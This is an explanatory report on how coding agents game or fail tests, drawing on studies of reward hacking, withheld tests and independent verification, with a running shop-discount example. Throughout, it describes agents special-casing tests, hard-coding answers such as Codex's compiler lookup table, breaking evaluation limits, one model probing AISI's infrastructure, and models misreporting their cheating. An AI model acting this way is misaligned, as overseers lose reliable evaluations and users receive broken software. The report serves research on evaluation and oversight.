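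Agents usually break the rules much less often on tasks they can complete honestly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that 3 of Claude Opus 5's 67 apparent passes on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, broke the benchmark's rules. On another benchmark, the same was true of 3 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 apparent passes, a sample too small to conclude much from.

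*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) looks for tampering in 504 steps of more ordinary coding work by four agents. The agents edited test files in 445 steps, which was expected because the task asked for new tests. They removed 101 lines containing assertions, though some removals may have been legitimate updates. They never marked a test to be skipped, and their version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

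### Whether agents admit it

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of rule-breaking in its own cybersecurity evaluations. In these evaluations, a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set limits. The study counts any step outside those limits as cheating, such as searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently try more or less often than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal.

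A configuration error made one evaluation impossible. The model working on it tried to reach AISI's infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model admitted the action, it often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the written reasoning nearly always mentioned the conflict between the test and the specification, but such a conflict is harder to overlook than the limits of a hacking exercise.

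Self-reports are even less useful for finding a shared misreading. An agent that has misread the discount can honestly answer that it followed the request and didn't tamper with anything.

### How training can reward the wrong answer

Developers train coding models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, tests score the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. If the tests accept wrong code, training can reinforce the behavior that produced it.

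Suppose a training task uses only the shop's €105 test. The model tries to work out the discount rule in half of its attempts and writes a special case for that order in the other half. Working out the rule is harder, so it passes 30% of the time, while the special case passes 90% of the time. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the change in the model's preference for a strategy is proportional to

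p × (r − r̄)

where p is how often the model uses the strategy, r is the strategy's average reward and r̄ is the average over all attempts, here 0.6. For working out the rule, this gives 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.15. For the special case, it gives 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = +0.15. Training therefore pushes the model toward the special case. If the task had a second test that caught every special case, r for that strategy would be 0, r̄ would be 0.15, and training would favor working out the rule instead.

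Tests that reject correct code can be worse, because an agent can then get credit only by departing from the specification, as in *ImpossibleBench*.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026, revised and extended in November), Rajan measured how often incorrect code passes tests. Rajan asked a model to write incorrect fixes that would pass the tests for 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified. A fix counted only if it behaved differently from the reference fix when run. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the problems, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%.

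The higher figure overstates the problem in two ways. The model had seen part of the reference fix, and when it had not, the rate fell to 32.0%. A fix that behaves differently from the reference can also be valid. In just 21.8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced a difference on an input that the problem report described.

These attacks show what the tests permit. To find out what they had actually rewarded, Rajan examined work used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had kept 5,016 records of agents' work because the resulting code passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these programs with the reference fixes:

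| Result | Programs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different answer on a case the problem report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| – judged a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |
| – judged harmless | 91 | 10.4% |
| – unclear | 18 | 2.1% |

The same approach found wrong fixes in 5.4% and 2.3% of the programs sampled from two other public training sets. Models made all of these judgements, and no person checked them.

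Some of the 60 wrong fixes exploited the tests, including one with a special case for the exact input a test checks. Others were incomplete, such as one that loaded only 400 of 589 components. In another training set, the tests for two tasks checked only unrelated work, so an agent could ignore the request and still get full reward. Faulty tests can therefore reward incomplete work, and presumably misread requests, as well as deliberate shortcuts.

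Rajan makes no claim about how much this harms the trained models. The audit cites an experiment on small Python exercises in which leaky tests changed performance on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. But Phan and colleagues cite controlled studies in which rewarding simple forms of gaming led models to tamper with their own rewards. The mechanism exists, but its effect in commercial training, where the data are private, is unknown.

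### Test changes in real projects

Two large studies have compared how agents and people change tests in ordinary software projects. At first sight they disagree. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, found that agents modify and delete tests less often than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, found that agents change tests more often and add more mocks. The two studies counted different things:

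| | Milanese and colleagues | Hora and Robbes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 114,134 merged pull requests, January 2025 to April 2026 | 1.25 million commits from 2025 |
| Projects | 391, in Java | 2,168, in TypeScript, JavaScript and Python |
| Test changes counted | Adding, modifying and deleting individual tests, separately | Adding or modifying a test file, together |
| Main comparison | Agents and people in the same project, adjusted for the size of the change | All commits combined |

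Hora and Robbes found that 23% of agents' commits (saved sets of changes) touched test files, compared with 13% of other commits. The 23% includes commits that only add new tests, so it doesn't show that agents changed existing ones. Milanese and colleagues also found that agents' pull requests, which propose merging one or more commits into a project, were more likely to change test code of some kind.

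In a typical project, among pull requests that touched tests, the share that added a test was about 7 to 10 percentage points higher when agents were involved than when people worked alone. The share that modified an existing test was 5 to 8 points lower, and the share that deleted one was 1 to 4 points lower.

When pull requests involving agents modified a test, they added an assertion 23.5% of the time, compared with 19.6% for people. The higher rate isn't necessarily a sign of stricter testing, because Milanese and colleagues count a rewritten assertion as one removed and one added. An agent that changed €85.50 to €95.00 in the shop's test would be counted as adding an assertion. They found no difference in how often assertions were removed. A modified test lost all of its own checks in 0.79% of cases involving agents and 0.49% of cases involving people alone, and these cases were concentrated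 in a few projects. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

The studies also measure mocks differently. Hora and Robbes searched test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", and found them in 36% of agents' test commits and 26% of other test commits. Milanese and colleagues counted only direct calls that create a mock inside a new test, and found no clear difference. Some of the gap reflects which projects use agents. When Hora and Robbes compared agents and people within the same projects, the typical rates were 36% for agents and 28% for people where agents were very active, and 27% for agents and 24% for people where they were less active.

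Smaller studies suggest that deleting tests is uncommon but sometimes concentrated. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers agents' fixes for slow software and reports that only 3 of the 472 fixes that changed tests mainly removed them. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) includes Java changes where the agents' tests hadn't improved coverage despite room for improvement. In fewer than 41 of these pull requests, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. The researchers didn't determine whether the deletions were justified.

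Studies of merged work also exclude changes that reviewers rejected. In Dipongkor and colleagues' data, developers had merged 1,346 of the 2,176 pull requests in which agents changed both code and tests. A merge doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the change carefully. In Milanese and colleagues' study, half of the pull requests involving agents were merged within 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for those by people alone. Neither large study can detect an edit that an agent made while working and undid before saving its changes.

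### Why a compliant agent can still drift

An agent that exploits or alters a test departs from a standard set by someone else, but no such standard exists when an agent writes the €95.00 test from scratch. In the pull-request data, the test would count as a new one with an assertion, which looks like good practice.

A low cheating rate is therefore weak evidence about hidden specification drift. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's 120 runs. But in *FeatureArc* it completed only about half of the features, and agents' own tests often passed on faulty code.

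The measures that reduce cheating don't prevent drift. Making test files read-only protects only tests that already exist. Telling the agent to put the specification first helps when it notices a conflict, but an agent that has misread the shop's sentence about the discount will see no conflict, because its code and its test both match its misreading.

The shop's own €85.50 test would create the missing conflict between test and code. An honest agent might then reconsider its reading or ask which price is right, but one that special-cased the order or edited the test would hide the misunderstanding again. Outside tests can correct a misreading only if the agent handles them honestly, but honesty isn't sufficient, because if the shop had tested only a €200 cart, even an honest agent would have had no reason to ask.

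## Tests written from a specification the coding agent did not write

If the shop writes down that the €100 threshold applies before the coupon, a separate tester can work out the expected prices from that rule instead of from the agent's interpretation. The shop can have a model turn the rule into tests rather than write them itself.

### An experiment with tickets and rules

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measures how much such rules help. In the experiment, a code model writes a small Python function from a ticket, a short request like those in a software team's task list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes tests without seeing the function, and repairs the function if any tests fail. The final function counts as correct if it passes a hand-written test suite that no model sees.

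One ticket asks for a function that expands ranges of integers, so that "2-5" gives [2, 3, 4, 5] and "7" gives [7]. The full specification has five rules:

1. "a-b" gives all the integers from a to b in ascending order, including both ends.
2. A single number gives a list containing only that number.
3. If a is greater than b, the function raises an error.
4. Malformed text raises an error.
5. Empty text raises an error.

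The ticket covers only inputs like "2-5" and "7". One model's function splits the text at the hyphens and counts from the first number to the second. It handles those correctly, but it returns an empty list for "5-1" and [1, 2] for "1-2-3", when both should raise an error.

The main comparison changes only the tester's prompt. In one condition, the tester gets the ticket and the rules, and writes one test per rule. In the other, it gets the ticket, writes the same number of tests, and is told to include invalid inputs, error conditions and boundary values. The hidden suite checks more than the rules cover, so a function that passes every rule-based test can still fail the suite.

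Haeri and Ghelichi wrote 18 tasks whose tickets leave out unusual cases. They studied eight of these most closely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each writing three versions of every function. Of the 48 versions, 30 were faulty. Some conditions measured only how many of these the tests caught:

| What the tester received besides the ticket | Faulty functions caught, out of 30 | Functions correct after repair |
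| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 38% |
| Nothing, but it wrote twice as many tests | 3 | 42% |
| An instruction to plan its tests first | 2 | – |
| An instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 | 60% |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 | – |
| The specification as a checklist, with one test per rule | 30 | 100% |

Tests written from the ticket alone did not raise the share of correct functions above the 38% that were correct before any testing. The checklist format helped a little. All three faults that the tester missed when given the paragraph were in a function that splits a sum of money. The tester had the relevant rule but didn't choose an input that would make the function break it.

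The researchers then added Claude Opus 4.8 as a third code model and allowed two rounds of repair for the tests based on the ticket and the edge-case instruction. With these tests, 62% of each model's functions ended up correct, compared with 100% with the rule-based tests, a gap of 38 percentage points. Opus initially wrote more correct functions, but its mistakes were harder to find without the rules. The ticket-based tests caught only 2 of its 11 faulty functions, compared with 11 of Haiku's 15. When OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did all the coding, testing and repair, the gaps were 28 and 19 points, respectively.

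The task most like the shop's discount is to write a function that formats a number of seconds as hours, minutes and seconds. Under the rules, it should leave out units that are zero, so an hour is "1h". This rule isn't in the ticket, and the ticket-based tests required "1h 0m 0s". The functions were repaired to produce that output, and none of the repaired functions was correct. Mutation testing wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the ticket-based tests for this function caught all 18 deliberate changes to a correct version, whereas the rule-based tests caught 14.

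### How solid the numbers are

The 30 faulty functions are versions of only five functions, six of each. Counting each task once, the rule-based tests led to more correct code on nine of the 18 tasks and tied on the other nine. This result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but the result for the eight main tasks alone is borderline (p = 0.06).

The advantage also varied between runs. When Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the testing step through a different service, Sonnet caught all 30 faulty functions without the rules, up from 18. Opus, which they also tried as a tester, caught half without the rules and all with the rules.

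The paper's abstract reports false alarms on 33% of checks for the ticket-based tests and none for the rule-based ones. This comparison covers three functions, and all the false alarms seem to come from one input, column 0, in a function that converts column numbers to Excel's column letters. The ticket-based tests expected an error, but the reference implementation returns empty text. The function should accept positive integers, but the specification doesn't cover 0, so it is debatable whether those tests were wrong.

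An experiment with eight functions from Python's standard library gives better evidence. The code models rebuilt the functions from incomplete tickets, and the real library's output was the standard for correctness. The ticket-based tests rejected correct code in 68% of checks, while the rule-based tests never rejected correct code.

False alarms can also make a test suite look good at finding faults. Haeri and Ghelichi count a faulty function as caught if any test fails, even if that test checks for the wrong result. On four functions that handle version numbers, the ticket-based tests caught all 14 faulty implementations but also rejected both correct ones.

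### Better tests or more information?

The rules contain information that the ticket lacks. A function that returns an empty list for "5-1" is consistent with the ticket but breaks a rule the code model never saw. The model repairing the function learns of that rule when a test fails, so the gain may come from telling the models what the requester wanted rather than from a better way of testing.

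An obvious way to find out would be to give the rules to the code model from the start, but none of the conditions did this:

| | Tester has only the ticket and the edge-case instruction | Tester also has the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code model has only the ticket | 62% correct | 100% correct |
| Code model also has the rules | Not tested | Not tested |

If the code model had written only correct functions once it had the rules, the tests would have had nothing to add.

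Haeri and Ghelichi address a related objection, that the rule-based tests just repeat the hidden suite. They reply that the hidden suite is broader, and that on four further tasks the rule-based tests caught only 9 of 12 faulty functions. For example, one function that splits a list into chunks should have rejected any chunk size below 1, but it accepted −1. The tester missed this because it tried 0, which the function rejected. This shows that the tests weren't copies of the hidden suite, but the code model still lacked information that the tester had.

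Other results in the paper suggest that the information in the specification matters most. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty functions instead of all 30. The tester's advantage also disappeared on 24 problems from HumanEval+, the public collection of exercises, when the rules came from the same problem descriptions that the code models were given. There, the rule-based tests caught 13 of 22 faulty functions and the ticket-based tests caught 14.

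The standard-library experiment comes closest to the missing comparison. In its first version, the tickets included the library function's name, and the code models reproduced the function almost perfectly. When the researchers used neutral names and incomplete descriptions, 47% of the functions were faulty. The models could infer the intended behavior from the original name, although it may also have helped them recall the library's code.

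Haeri and Ghelichi found no advantage for the rules on the eight algorithmic tasks, but all 45 valid solutions were correct. With no faults to catch, these tasks can't show whether the rules help catch them.

The researchers could also have chosen unusual cases that suited their method. They partly address this with six tasks whose rules come from published standards or common conventions, including the formats of internet addresses, web colors and ISBNs. The rule-based tests caught every fault, compared with 32% for the ticket-based tests. Eight ticket-based suites together caught 15 of the 29 faulty functions, no more than two suites together did. However, the researchers still chose the tasks and wrote tickets that left the rules out.

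*E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs, avoids this difference in information by limiting its hidden tests to behavior that the coder's specification states or that follows from a standard convention in the field. A failure is then more likely to mean that the model overlooked or misunderstood something it could have known.

The shop should therefore give its pricing rule to both the coding agent and the tester. Giving the agent the rule can prevent the mistake, and if the agent misunderstands it, a tester working separately from the same rule can catch the error. Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment doesn't show how often a tester would catch such errors, because their code models never had the rules.

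### When an agent writes the specification too

Developers can save effort by asking a model to write the rules. Haeri and Ghelichi had Sonnet derive rules from the tickets for their eight main tasks. Tests based on these rules caught only 47% of the faults, because the rules mostly restated the tickets. When the prompt asked for error and boundary conditions, the tests caught every fault but raised false alarms on 33% of the correct functions. For instance, one of Sonnet's rules required a function for reading Roman numerals to reject lowercase letters, which the real specification allows.

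The researchers estimate that a person would have to add or correct only five rules across the eight tasks, but that person has to know what the function should do in each case.

In practice, the specification may come from the same agent as the code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examines student projects that used spec-driven development, in which a written specification guides the coding agent. In six of the projects, agents had committed every specification. One student's prompt was "you can write the spec". GitHub's Spec Kit, a toolkit for spec-driven development, also has the agent draft the specification, which the developer then reviews. If the developer overlooks a misreading in the draft, even a separate tester will follow it, as with the planner's specification in Anthropic's harness.

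A specification that is correct at first can also become outdated. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and studied online discussions and public projects. Participants mainly described comparing the code with the specification when they finished a change, rather than continuing to compare them over time. Including implementation details in a specification may help agents, but it makes the specification more likely to become outdated.

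Some projects already have rules that people wrote for other people. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) benchmarks whether agents follow such rules. Claude Opus 5 turned 823 mandatory rules into automatic checks, working from their text. If an agent's work never triggers a rule, the check returns "inapplicable" instead of a pass. The shop's tests could likewise report "inapplicable" for the threshold rule when they include only a €200 cart.

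### Independent verification and validation

Builders of spacecraft and submarines have long paid separate organizations to check critical software, a practice called independent verification and validation, or IV&V. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) requires three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers take no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem.
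- Managerial independence means that they belong to a different organization, choose what to test and how, and can report problems without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers' organization doesn't control their budget.

Technical independence is the kind most relevant to a shared misreading, and it depends on what information the checkers use as well as who they are. NASA's checkers use documents such as concept studies and descriptions of how people will operate the system. They can also attend the developers' technical meetings, but they don't rely on the developers' interpretation. The National Academies Press chapter on the Space Shuttle's software adds that checkers should have their own testing tools where practical, because a shared tool could hide an error from both teams.

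The chapter describes four arrangements, from the most independent to the least:

| Arrangement | Who checks the software | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | An outside team that reports to a part of the customer's organization not directly involved in development | Greater separation tends to slow feedback |
| Modified | A separate company that gets its money and instructions from the same organization as the developers | Only partial independence of management |
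| Internal | A team in the developers' company that reports to different managers | A shared culture makes it prone to the same omissions |
| Embedded | A team that works beside the developers under the same management and uses their checklists | It may approve the group's mistakes without noticing |

An evaluator agent that works from the planner's specification and agrees the criteria with the coding agent resembles the embedded arrangement. Haeri and Ghelichi's tester is harder to classify. When Sonnet wrote the functions, the same model tested them, so the tester wasn't independent of the coder. Sonnet caught 7 of its own 15 faulty functions without the rules and all 15 with them. On these tasks, giving the same tester outside information made a large difference.

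But Haeri and Ghelichi's tester takes the rules as given, whereas NASA's checkers must also examine whether the requirements are correct, consistent and complete. In the shop's case, they could ask whether the threshold applies before or after the coupon, ideally before anyone wrote the code.

NASA set up its IV&V program after the 1986 Challenger accident. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), the program employed 273 people in May 2014. It cost $37.5 million in fiscal year 2013, including $25.2 million for the checking and $12.3 million for facilities and administration. In 2014, NASA identified 17 projects that needed IV&V but could fund it for only 13. The other four had to accept the risk or reduce it another way.

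The budget had risen to $43.3 million by 2024, as Beard reported in *The Dominion Post*. The White House proposed cutting it to $13.8 million for 2026, but Congress rejected almost all of the proposed cuts to NASA, according to House Science Committee Democrats (2026).

The savings from IV&V are harder to measure. *Rocket science and big money*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes NASA's claim of $1.6 billion in benefits for 2006, which NASA calculated by multiplying its $19 million spending on IV&V by a supposed return of 83 to 1. NASA's *ROI Example* uses openly hypothetical numbers. Suppose a program has 100 faults, each of which costs $1,000 to fix during testing or $10,000 once the software is in use. If the developers find 75 during testing and the other 25 surface in use, the repairs cost $325,000. If independent testers find 15 of those 25 during testing, the total falls to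 $190,000. In this example, independent testing saves money if it costs less than $135,000.

Models make the testing itself much cheaper. Haeri and Ghelichi estimate that writing, testing and repairing functions with Sonnet cost about $7 per thousand tasks, not counting the human work of deciding the rules.

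## Tests the coding agent never sees

Haeri and Ghelichi used a hand-written test suite that no model saw to decide which functions were correct. An agent can't write special cases for tests it hasn't seen. And if whoever wrote the tests worked from what the requester wanted, the tests don't contain the agent's misreading of the request.

The second benefit depends on who writes the tests, not on whether the agent can see them. Suppose the model that misread the discount also writes a withheld test for a €108 cart with a €10 coupon. The shop would charge €88.20, but the test requires €98.00, so the agent's code passes by returning the same wrong total. Hiding the test doesn't change s, the chance that the tests share the misreading.

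| | Tests written from the agent's misreading | Tests written from what the shop meant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent sees them | They reveal neither the misreading nor special cases | They can correct the misreading, but the agent can write special cases for them |
| The agent never sees them | They can reveal special cases but not the misreading | They can reveal both |

Withholding tests also keeps an honest agent from using them to correct itself as it works. The tests reveal a mistake only after the agent has finished, and somebody then has to decide how much to tell the agent about the failure.

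### Features that work alone but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses withheld tests to measure how much visible ones overstate the quality of an agent's work. Each of its 30 tasks is to build a piece of systems software. The reference implementations range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

The agent gets a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The withheld tests, an average of 93 per task, combine those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a withheld test does both in the same query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference implementation passes both sets of tests. The gap is

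Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test is the share of withheld tests it passes. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the withheld ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

An outer program ran each agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to improve next. Final visible scores were close to perfect in most settings. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies tested.

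Larger projects had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. Size is a weak predictor, though, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's models would probably do better than Opus 4.6, but no model in the study eliminated the gap.

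Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew. One reason is that a search guided by visible scores can discard better code. In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked them up. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones, but the search selected the lookup table.

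*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports the same finding as *SpecBench*. It covers four systems that repeatedly alter programs and keep the best ones. For two of the systems, private scores fell on at least 30% of the problems even though public scores had risen.

### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues interpret any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the withheld tests add no requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass them. But a program can fall short of its specification without any gaming. An agent will also produce a gap if it tries to build a proper database but can't make the parts work together, or if it misunderstands how the parts should interact.

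The paper's evidence supports this objection. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more programs had features that missed edge cases or didn't share information. In the database with the 65-point gap, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table, and the researchers accept that this was not deliberate.

The researchers also tried adding tests of combinations to the visible set. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. They conclude that some combinations are simply hard to implement.

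The clearest evidence comes from a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for another project, which used a different test suite from *SpecBench*'s. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the withheld ones. Fitting the visible tests can't explain that 14.5-point gap, since they played no part in the compiler's development. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two. The compiler accepted these programs instead of reporting an error, and its original test suite never checked for that.

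*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, contains a similar mixture. Eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the withheld ones. One of the eleven had hard-coded its two visible cases. More often, the agents these runs built didn't work. Across all runs that started from scratch, 58% of the recorded attempts at withheld cases failed basic validity checks, nearly always because they crashed or timed out.

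*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models and found a sizable gap between scores on visible and hidden cases, but very little cheating. Fourteen models each made eight attempts at 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could compare scores, agents averaged 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases they had. Agents tried to raise their scores without doing the intended work in only 38 of the 2,912 runs, or 1.3%.

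The gap averaged 10.6 points when the hidden cases resembled the provided ones and 23.8 points when the researchers designed them to differ, for example by using data from other machines. About one software run in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

When the researchers asked the agents to forecast both scores, the agents predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. On two tasks, agents got another hour to work, and telling them to validate every change against the provided cases made no measurable difference to their final scores. Cole and colleagues suggest that the checks covered the same kinds of cases the agents already had.

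The *OWE-Bench* team rejected tasks that models already did well on, so the gap on everyday work may be smaller.

### Detecting cheating and detecting faults

*EvilGenie*, the reward-hacking benchmark, seems to find withheld tests much less useful. Its agents worked on 154 hard programming-contest problems in folders where they could read and edit the visible tests. For each problem, the researchers withheld a random 30% of the tests, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents. They also asked other models to judge whether each solution cheated, and people reviewed the suspicious ones.

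On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI produced 435 solutions. Nine of them passed all the visible tests but failed a withheld one. Two of these had hard-coded answers, and three used shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three more solutions used shortcuts but passed every test, visible and withheld. As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known case of cheating.

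That comparison may overstate the judges' accuracy. People mainly reviewed solutions that a judge or an automatic check had flagged, so cheating that every method missed would usually count as honest work. The researchers still consider withheld tests useful as a first filter that takes few resources to run, because no hard-coded solution to a sound problem passed them all.

Contest solutions in *EvilGenie* are short enough for a judge to read in full, and a list of memorized answers stands out, while a *SpecBench* program can have tens of thousands of lines. *EvilGenie* draws its withheld tests from the same pool as the visible ones, so a shortcut that passes one group will often pass the other. The withheld tests in *SpecBench* check combinations that the visible tests leave out. *EvilGenie* is also meant to detect cheating, whereas the gap in *SpecBench* includes every kind of failure.

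For detecting hidden specification drift, failures on withheld tests matter more than evidence of cheating. A judge looking for cheating would find nothing suspicious in the agent's discount function, but a withheld test that checks for €85.50 would fail.

Reading alone can also miss faults in more complex work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives its judge a working environment and tells it to rerun suspicious calculations. Some problems, such as test data leaking into a model's training data, may not be visible in the written record of the agent's work.

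### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Agents doing scientific research often change a method, measure its score and try again, so they have many chances to fit the method to the evaluator. Several recent systems therefore run the evaluator separately. *Scientist World* (2026) keeps the withheld tests and reference scores out of the agent's environment while the agent works. Once the method is ready, the system makes it read-only and runs an evaluator created from a clean copy. If the run crashes, the agent gets five turns to fix problems such as missing packages, but it can't change the method.

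*MELD* (2026) runs private evaluators outside the agents' workspace and restores protected scoring files before each validation. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a separate process calculates the score, so a program can't get a good score just by reporting one.

*OWE-Bench* has a similar arrangement, and none of its agents' attempts to tamper with the grader raised a score. But this kind of protection preserves the evaluator as written, including any misreading by its author.

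### What feedback gives away

An evaluator's reports can also reveal too much. In the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which used recordings of Quran recitation, the list of failures included the expected answers. For the second study, the researchers removed those answers and set aside 107 of the 258 examples. They told the agents that a withheld set existed and scored the final programs on it themselves.

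A withheld test can become a target even if the agent sees only a pass or fail result. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behavior through a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. The agents never saw the test code.

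In six runs, the agents got no feedback from the suite, and their libraries passed 148 to 189 tests. In the other twelve, the agents could run the suite and see each test's name and result. Eleven of their libraries passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth run, the agent never ran the suite, and its library passed 161.

The feedback helped the agents find missing behavior, but in seven of the twelve runs, the agent had built some of that behavior directly into the demonstration page. The library either lacked it or contained code for it that the page never used, and one run produced no library at all. When the researchers disabled parts of the libraries to confirm this, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed in one run, while 12 of the 29 failed in another run where the page used the library.

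In six of the runs with access to the suite, the instructions described it as a development aid, not the goal. The problem still occurred in two of those six, compared with five of the six with looser instructions.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence that a pass provides. Suppose a faulty program has a chance f of passing a withheld suite. If an agent submits k faulty programs and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

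1 − (1 − f)^k

If f is 5%, a single faulty program has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64% if the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that misreads the discount the same way every time may never pass, while one that adjusts its code after each failure may pass much sooner.

A project can reduce this problem by keeping two withheld sets of tests, one for feedback and one to run once at the end. It can also show the agent some tests safely. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents a series of requests and compared runs where the agents could see the tests for earlier requests with runs where they couldn't. For the two models with clean data in both conditions, visible tests raised success rates by 4 to 5 percentage points. They helped protect existing features and revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on. The shop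 could show the agent the tests for finished features and withhold only those for the new discount.

### When the withheld test is wrong

An agent can't point out a mistake in a test it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed.

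In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

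OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set are broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a separate audit that found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. Tests can also be too lenient. In OpenAI's audit, human reviewers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

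Tests taken from public projects may not stay secret, either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. This is much less likely to happen with a company's private tests.

Some of *DevIntent*'s hidden tests are an unfair measure of an agent's ability because they check unstated behavior. Such tests can still be useful to the person who made the request. If a withheld test that expects €85.50 failed, and somebody confirmed that the test was right, the shop would learn that its request hadn't conveyed what it wanted.

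Writing the tests also takes work, but agents can do it well when they have a trusted answer to compare against, according to *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026). The agents were given contest problems, each with one human reference solution, and wrote tests to expose faulty submissions. On submissions known to be faulty, their suites' detection rates were at most 1.7 percentage points below that of the official hidden suites. Codex also found faulty programs that the official suites had accepted, and the paper lists 589 verified cases. To test the new discount, an agent would need the shop's full pricing rule in place of a reference solution.

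### Withheld scenarios at StrongDM

StrongDM, which makes access-management and security software, uses withheld tests in its own development. Its AI team forbids people to write or review code. Simon Willison discusses the company's approach on his blog and asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and the tests.

In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's chief technology officer, reports that the company's coding agents soon began taking shortcuts, such as writing `return true` to satisfy a narrow test. They could also rewrite tests stored with the code. The team switched to scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase. The software runs through the scenarios with simulated copies of services such as Slack and Jira. The team uses a model to judge the results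 and measures "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

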